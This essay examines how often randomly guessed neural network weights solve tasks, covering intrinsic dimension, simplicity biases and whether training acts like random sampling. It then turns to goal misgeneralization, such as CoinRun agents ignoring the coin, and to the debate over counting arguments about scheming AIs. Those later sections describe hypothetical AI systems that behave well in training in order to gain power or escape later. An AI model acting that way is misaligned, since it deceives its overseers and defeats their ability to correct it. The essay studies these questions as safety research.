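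To measure the region, they pick a random direction and search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. They repeat this for many directions. In two dimensions, the area of such a region is π times the average of r². With n weights, the volume is

V = Vₙ · E[rⁿ],

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius one and E[rⁿ] is the average over all directions. To get a probability instead of a raw volume, they add up the density of the initialisation distribution along each line.

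The power n makes this average very hard to estimate. Their smallest network, which recognises handwritten digits, has 4,810 weights, so a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10^20 times as much. A few directions in which the region extends unusually far therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 10 units along half of its axes and 1 unit along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius √10 (about 3.2). But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary, so nearly every measured distance is close to 1.4. With 4,810 weights, an estimate based on these distances is too small by a factor of about 10^1,700.

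The estimate is correct on average, but only because of extremely rare samples that are enormous. It is very unlikely to be much too large: since it is never negative, Markov's inequality gives it at most a one in 10^m chance of being at least 10^m times its average. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, and when two versions of the method disagree, they trust the larger result.

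Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound by importance sampling, choosing the more informative directions more often and correcting for this afterwards. They stretch the random directions towards weights that have little effect on the output. To decide how much to stretch, they use the record that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps of how large the gradient for each weight tends to be. For the ellipsoid, the ideal stretch would turn the region into a ball, and a single direction would then give the exact volume. For real networks the estimates rose considerably, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

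The estimated chance of drawing weights that behave like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its initialisation distribution is about one in 10^360,000,000. This is equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights. An ordinary file uses only 32 bits to store a weight, so either the region of weights with this behaviour is much larger than estimated, or training has moved many weights to values that the initialisation would hardly ever produce.

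The hit rate for models as good as Pythia could be far higher than this, even if the estimate for the region were exact. The region contains only networks that give nearly the same answers as Pythia, and networks that answer differently could be just as good. The region also leaves out copies with their hidden units in a different order, though counting them would make little difference. A layer of 512 units can be reordered in about 2^3,875 ways, so including those copies would take fewer than 4,000 bits off the 1.2 billion.

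The method may be more useful for comparing networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra penalty that made it do badly on a separate set of images. The second did worse on new images, and its region was smaller. The regions also shrank during training.

The Pythia estimate does not involve a task or a return. For a controller, researchers could compare action probabilities in a fixed set of situations. But a slightly different policy can soon reach situations outside that set, so two controllers that look almost identical in the comparison could still earn very different returns. Defining the region by return would avoid this problem, but each distance would then depend on noisy scores from many episodes.

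### Training inside random slices

Li and colleagues asked how many numbers have to be adjustable for training to succeed. They set all D weights of a network to random starting values θ₀ and then allowed them to change only in d random directions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that start at zero. Training adjusts only z, so the network stays on a d-dimensional slice through parameter space. Li and colleagues increased d until training reached 90% of an ordinary trained network's performance, and they call that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

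The paper's introductory example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave a flat, 990-dimensional set of solutions, so a random ten-dimensional slice is enough to intersect it.

The next table shows some of their measurements. They trained the three control policies with evolution strategies (ES).

| Task | Number of weights | Intrinsic dimension |
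|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| Making a humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Pong from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Recognising digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Recognising digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Memorising random labels for digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |

The pendulum task is a version of CartPole in a more realistic simulator, and a linear CartPole policy also has only four parameters. But Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 25 for CartPole when they used DQN to train a network with two layers of 400 units. One likely reason is that DQN's network has to predict future rewards, while a policy trained by ES only has to choose the right action. The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on more than the task.

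The measured dimension also depends on how well the search works inside the slice. If ES fails to find a good policy that the slice contains, the measured dimension is too high. Some humanoid runs succeeded with as few as 400 dimensions, though success was reliable only at 700.

Li and colleagues tested 20 fully connected networks on handwritten digits. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33. Most of the extra weights evidently added ways to represent a solution without adding constraints it had to satisfy.

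In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) proved something similar for networks with one hidden layer, where one network has to reproduce another exactly. If the target has R hidden units and D inputs, and the network being trained has M hidden units, the intrinsic dimension lies between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. For a target with 5 hidden units and 100 inputs, a network with 50 hidden units has 5,100 weights and an intrinsic dimension between 540 and 555. A network with 500 hidden units has 51,000 weights, but its intrinsic dimension is only between 990 and 1,005.

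Other researchers use slices to make policy search easier. The method in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Guide Exploration in Robot Policy Learning?* (2026) searches a few directions and keeps recalculating them from recent changes to the policy. Because these directions follow the progress of training, success in them is weak evidence about random slices.

### Why a low dimension does not fix the volume

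In three-dimensional space, a random line crosses an infinite plane with probability one, because it misses only if it is parallel to the plane. If the points on the plane are the solutions, a one-dimensional search along the line is enough to reach one. But a random point has zero probability of landing on the plane, because the plane has no thickness.

If the plane passes through the origin and is 0.1 units thick, about 4% of points drawn from a standard normal distribution fall inside it. If it is a millionth of a unit thick, only one point in 2.5 million does. A random line crosses both planes, so the intrinsic dimension is one in both cases, although the hit rates differ by a factor of 100,000.

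A set with a large volume can also have a high intrinsic dimension, which Araya and colleagues define as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional slice is certain to meet the solutions. They prove that every bounded set has the highest possible intrinsic dimension. For example, a ball of radius 2 around the origin contains 74% of the points drawn from the same distribution, but a random line misses it 14% of the time and a random plane misses it 5% of the time. The ball therefore has an intrinsic dimension of three, while a plane of solutions has an intrinsic dimension of one, even though the ball contains most of the points and the plane contains none. Araya and colleagues suggest that requiring a slice to succeed only with high probability may work better in practice.

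Good policies are more like the thick plane than the thin one. If a policy scores above the threshold, it will usually still do so after a tiny change to all its weights, so good policies fill solid regions. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which such a region is narrow, but it doesn't measure how narrow the region is.

In the example with ten sums, suppose each sum has to be within 0.1 of its target and we draw all 1,000 weights from a standard normal distribution. The chance of getting all ten sums right is about one in 7 × 10^21, a difficulty of 72 bits. If each sum has to be within 0.001, the difficulty rises to 139 bits, but the intrinsic dimension is still about ten.

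For policies, we can treat the intrinsic dimension as a rough value for k in the earlier formula q^k, the hit rate when the weights must meet k independent conditions, each with probability q. With four conditions and q = 1/2, the hit rate is about 6%, close to the 3% that Oller and colleagues measured for linear networks on CartPole. With 700 conditions, as for the humanoid, the difficulty is 700 bits if q is 1/2 and about 4,650 bits if q is 1/100. Li and colleagues did not measure anything like q, and they caution that their experiments estimate the dimension of the solution set, not its volume.

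## From hit rates to a prior over policies and goals

Two networks can earn the same return in training but behave differently in a new situation. A hit rate counts both as successes, so it doesn't show which policy successful weights usually produce. That depends on the prior over policies, the probability P(π) that randomly drawn weights compute policy π.

### Adding up the good policies

The hit rate is the sum of this prior over every policy whose expected return J(π) reaches the threshold s:

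p(s) = Σ P(π), over all π with J(π) ≥ s.

If we draw networks at random and keep only those that reach the threshold, a good policy π makes up a share P(π)/p(s) of the networks we keep.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and earns one point for walking to a coin at one end. There is also an exit, and in training the coin and the exit are always at the same end. The network receives two numbers. The first, c, is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The second, e, is 3 or −3 for the exit, which is bigger and gives a stronger signal. The agent walks right if w₁c + w₂e is positive and left if it is negative. With both weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, this network can produce four policies:

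| Policy | Share of random networks | Return in training | Return with coin and exit at opposite ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the exit | 39.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Walk to the coin | 10.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Walk away from the exit | 39.8% | 0 | 1 |
| Walk away from the coin | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |

The hit rate in training is 50% (39.8% + 10.2%), and about 80% of the successful networks walk to the exit. If the coin gave the stronger signal, 80% would walk to the coin, but the hit rate would still be 50%. Drawing more networks would estimate the hit rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal this difference. We have to put the coin and the exit at opposite ends to see it.

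When observations can take any value, there are infinitely many policies, and each may have a probability of zero. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a fixed list of inputs and counting networks as one function if they give the same output for each input.

### An argument for simple policies

The success of random search might seem to tell us what kind of policy training will find. The argument needs three premises:

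1. Random weights produce a given simple function far more often than a given complicated one.
2. Simple policies are good enough for the task.
3. Training produces each policy about as often as random sampling would, if we kept only the samples with a high return.

If all three are true, trained agents should tend to follow simple policies. The first two would also explain why guessing sometimes works. But a high hit rate does not prove them, because a huge number of complicated policies, each very rare, could also add up to a high hit rate.

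### Random networks favour simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured the prior over functions for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

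Some functions came up repeatedly. Their probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function is half as likely as the most common one, the third is a third as likely, and so on. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely, though sampling can only confirm the upper part of this range. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect.

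Even so, most random networks may not compute simple functions. If Zipf's law holds over the whole range, the 10^19 most common functions share only about half of the probability. The other half is spread over vastly more functions, each extremely rare.

A bias towards simple functions can also lower the hit rate. Peleg and Hein point out that random networks may favour giving the same answer to every input, which makes them less likely than coin tosses to fit a small training set with two classes. The bias raises the hit rate only if some of the favoured functions are good.

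Simplicity also depends on the network. "Walk to the coin" and "walk to the exit" are equally short in English, but in the corridor example one is four times as common as the other because the two signals differ in strength.

Most of the evidence for this bias comes from Boolean functions and image classifiers. *SimBa* (2024) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by scoring an architecture on how simple its functions are at initialisation. It uses untrained networks because an agent's data keep changing during training, which makes trained networks hard to compare. The score is meant to predict how simple the trained network will be, but the evidence for that link comes mainly from other kinds of learning.

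### When simple policies are good enough

Some control tasks don't need complicated policies. Oller and colleagues guessed network weights at random and concluded from the results that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. Mania and colleagues made simulated robots walk with linear policies. In a few Atari games, an agent can score well by holding down one button.

But a linear policy may not be simple in the relevant sense, because it may need a large table of fairly precise weights that random draws might very rarely produce. No one has shown that guessing can produce a walking humanoid, and training one within a random subspace of parameter space took about 700 adjustable numbers.

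Hit rates are most useful as evidence that a simple policy is enough for a task, as when a small random sample contains several good policies and they all follow a short rule such as "push the way the pole is leaning". The result doesn't carry over to tasks where random guessing fails.

### Training compared with random sampling

Valle Pérez and colleagues also checked whether training finds each function about as often as random sampling does. They gave their Boolean network part of a target function and compared two training algorithms with an approximation to random sampling. The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. Plain SGD could not fit the training data, so the comparison does not cover it.

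In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones, and repeated the training from a million random starts. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 new images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different sets of answers.

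Guessing weights until a network fits 10,000 images is impractical, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of infinitely wide random networks that they could condition on the training data directly. The same few tens of answer sets accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and sampling, and the two probabilities for each set usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Trained networks got 1.9% of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.6% for sampling. The probabilities also correlated well for clothing pictures, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

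The number 10^30 makes this agreement seem more surprising than it is. Both methods get about 98 of the 100 images right, so their answers vary mostly on a few hard ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of getting several images wrong is roughly the product of the probabilities of getting each one wrong. If the same images are about equally hard for both methods, their probabilities for whole answer sets will match too.

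Peleg and Hein, who guessed the weights of real networks, found that training from a standard initialisation did much better than guessing. Their result may differ from that of Mingard and colleagues partly because Peleg and Hein used only 16 training images. It may also matter that the Gaussian process in the main digit experiment was fitted to outputs of 1 and −1, while guessing accepts any network that gets the right answers, however narrowly. When Mingard and colleagues required only right answers, they had to use a rougher approximation, and the agreement was looser.

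In matrix factorisation, sampling and training provably differ. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, guessing in very wide networks becomes no better than drawing one network and ignoring the data. This is because the entries of the table such a network produces are almost independent, so matching some of them provides no information about the rest. Earlier work proved that gradient descent can do well on new data in this model.

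Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling in this way. A version of gradient descent with added noise does in principle, but only after unrealistically long training. The prior seems to be a good first approximation of what some classifiers learn, but a poor substitute for training when data are scarce or the layers are very wide.

### When the agent's behaviour changes its data

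There seems to be no direct comparison of this kind for reinforcement learning. It would be harder to interpret, because a classifier gets the same training images whatever its weights are, while an agent's experience depends on its actions. For example, an agent that always turns left gets no data about what is on the right. The policy that training reaches can therefore depend on the earlier policies it passed through, as it did for the humanoids that got stuck standing still. Random sampling avoids this dependence because it scores each network independently.

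Comparing good random networks with trained ones would take little compute for CartPole. At a hit rate of 3%, about 33,000 random networks would include 1,000 good ones, and testing them would take about ten minutes at the speed Oller and colleagues reported. Someone could then train 1,000 networks to the same standard and compare how both groups act in a fixed set of states, including some that neither group normally visits.

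*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing work, though it is theoretical. It defines a gradual version of conditioning on return, which multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by exp(−nG). Here n is the number of recorded episodes and G is the policy's regret, or how far its expected return falls short of the best possible. If two settings have equal prior probability, then after 100 episodes the one with 0.1 less regret is about 22,000 times more likely than the other. In practice G has to be estimated from the episodes. Other versions of the agent may have recorded them, so each episode is weighted by how likely the policy being evaluated was to produce it, relative to the policy that recorded it.

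Under some conditions on the task, Elliott and colleagues prove that regions of parameter space then compete on the quantity

nG + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest value gets the most probability. Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which is low when a relatively large volume of nearby settings does almost equally well. They treat it as a measure of complexity. A simple policy can win while n is small even if its regret is higher. For example, if a complicated policy has 0.1 less regret but a coefficient that is higher by 100, it takes over after about 9,100 episodes.

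They compared this prediction with ordinary training in a game where a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to go up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimated coefficient averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages, and regret fell sharply whenever the coefficient rose.

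So training moved from simple policies to complicated ones, as the theory predicts. But Elliott and colleagues did not test whether training reaches each policy as often as sampling would, and they call the exact relationship between training and sampling an open problem.

### The agent that ignored the coin

If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

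Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, it was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. It had learned something like "move right", which had always earned the full reward in training.

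Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Without such levels, the agent still missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a network may learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one because it can represent the substitute more simply, and they cite Valle Pérez and colleagues. They also suggest that a substitute may be easier to learn because it provides more frequent feedback. The experiment does not separate these explanations or measure how often random networks that finish a level would follow the coin.

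The corridor example shows how a few unusual levels can change which policies pass. If the coin and the exit are at opposite ends in 2% of training episodes, walking to the exit earns 0.98 on average and walking to the coin earns 1. With a threshold of 0.95, both policies pass, and most successful networks walk to the exit. If the threshold is raised to 0.99, only the networks that walk to the coin pass, and the hit rate falls from 50% to 10%.

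*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can nearly maximise average return while pursuing the wrong goal, because it loses little if the situations that expose the difference are rare. It also proves that this cannot happen when training minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

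### Counting possible goals

In the corridor, only two policies succeed in training. More capable AI systems might behave well in training while having any of many goals. Some researchers have tried to predict these systems' goals by counting the possible ones.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. In the strict counting argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers, and training will probably produce one. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason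 to think training would avoid them. Carlsmith concedes that this is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that get those problems right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions get most other problems wrong. If counting functions were a good way to predict what a network learns, this one should have failed on new problems, but it did fairly well.

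Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and they reject it altogether. They also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could fill in at random. In their view, a goal is a description of how a system behaves, so we should predict the behaviour first. They estimate the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

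In the discussion below their essay, several people replied that the addition example counts the wrong things. Training searches over weights, and many more weight settings compute a simple function than a complicated one. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger was among those who defended a counting argument corrected in this way.

Suppose the training data for the Boolean network of Valle Pérez and colleagues fix 64 of the 128 answers, and the most common function fits them. About 2^64 other functions fit them too. If each of these had the average probability of 2^−128, their total would be 2^−64, or about one in 18 billion billion, compared with 1% for the common function. The real total is higher, because some of the others are simple too. But weighting functions by the prior still makes the common function a strong favourite, when it would have almost no chance if all functions counted equally.

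With this correction, the addition example no longer refutes counting arguments, but they lose much of their original appeal. Their conclusion now depends on the total prior probability of the networks that pursue the possible goals, not on how many such goals there are. One participant in the discussion asked what counting adds once the possibilities have weights. Some defenders replied that they had always meant a weighted count and that most of the weight would still fall on goals people don't want, but nobody has measured where the weight falls for a capable model.

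More addition problems would expose a network that had only memorised the first 992, but more training of the same kind would not expose a successful schemer, because it would pass every test in training. Similarly, more ordinary episodes cannot separate the two successful policies in the corridor. Whether training produced a schemer or an honest model would then depend on the prior and the path of training.

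The two sides disagree about that prior. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. A commenter on the other side argues that a design which picks up an arbitrary goal takes less information to specify than one with a particular goal. The commenter grants that deception needs extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but thinks this may matter very little.

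They also draw different lessons from CoinRun. One critic of counting arguments points out that a few randomly placed coins corrected the agent's behaviour, although countless strange policies would also have fitted those levels. The reply is that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme, so they are not examples of agents that pass their training on purpose.

The May 2026 essay *counting arguments in ai safety* compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc. Likewise, the essay argues, "most goals are bad" means little without a description of the process that produces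 the goals.

One reader proposed considering every possible setting of an enormous language model's weights at a fixed numerical precision. Some settings would produce a superintelligent model, and the reader expected only a vanishingly small share of these models to be friendly. The essay's author called this a more reasonable starting point, but compared it to considering every possible set of DNA, where hardly any of the organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would have legs, even though evolution produces legs easily. Counting every setting equally also differs from drawing weights from the distribution that developers use to initialise a model, and neither accounts for training. The author still accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence.

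### What successful guesses reveal about goals

The dispute about goals is over how the prior divides its probability among policies that all score well in training. A measured hit rate adds these policies together, so it can show that simple policies are enough for a task, but not how the probability is divided among them. If a random network solves CartPole, we know that its weights keep the pole up, but this gives no reason to say that the network is trying to keep the pole up, or that it would do so if the task changed.

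Random sampling could provide better evidence if researchers also tested the successful networks in situations where different goals lead to different actions. They could randomly sample small networks for a simple cheese game with the cheese always in the corner, keep the ones that reach the cheese, and then move it. The share that still reached it would show how the prior divides between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese". Running the same test on trained networks would show whether training changes that share.

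We would learn little about scheming from such an experiment, because networks small enough to find by guessing their parameters cannot recognise that they are in training and plan around it. For models that might be able to, the estimated volumes in parameter space are far too small for anyone to find even one example this way.
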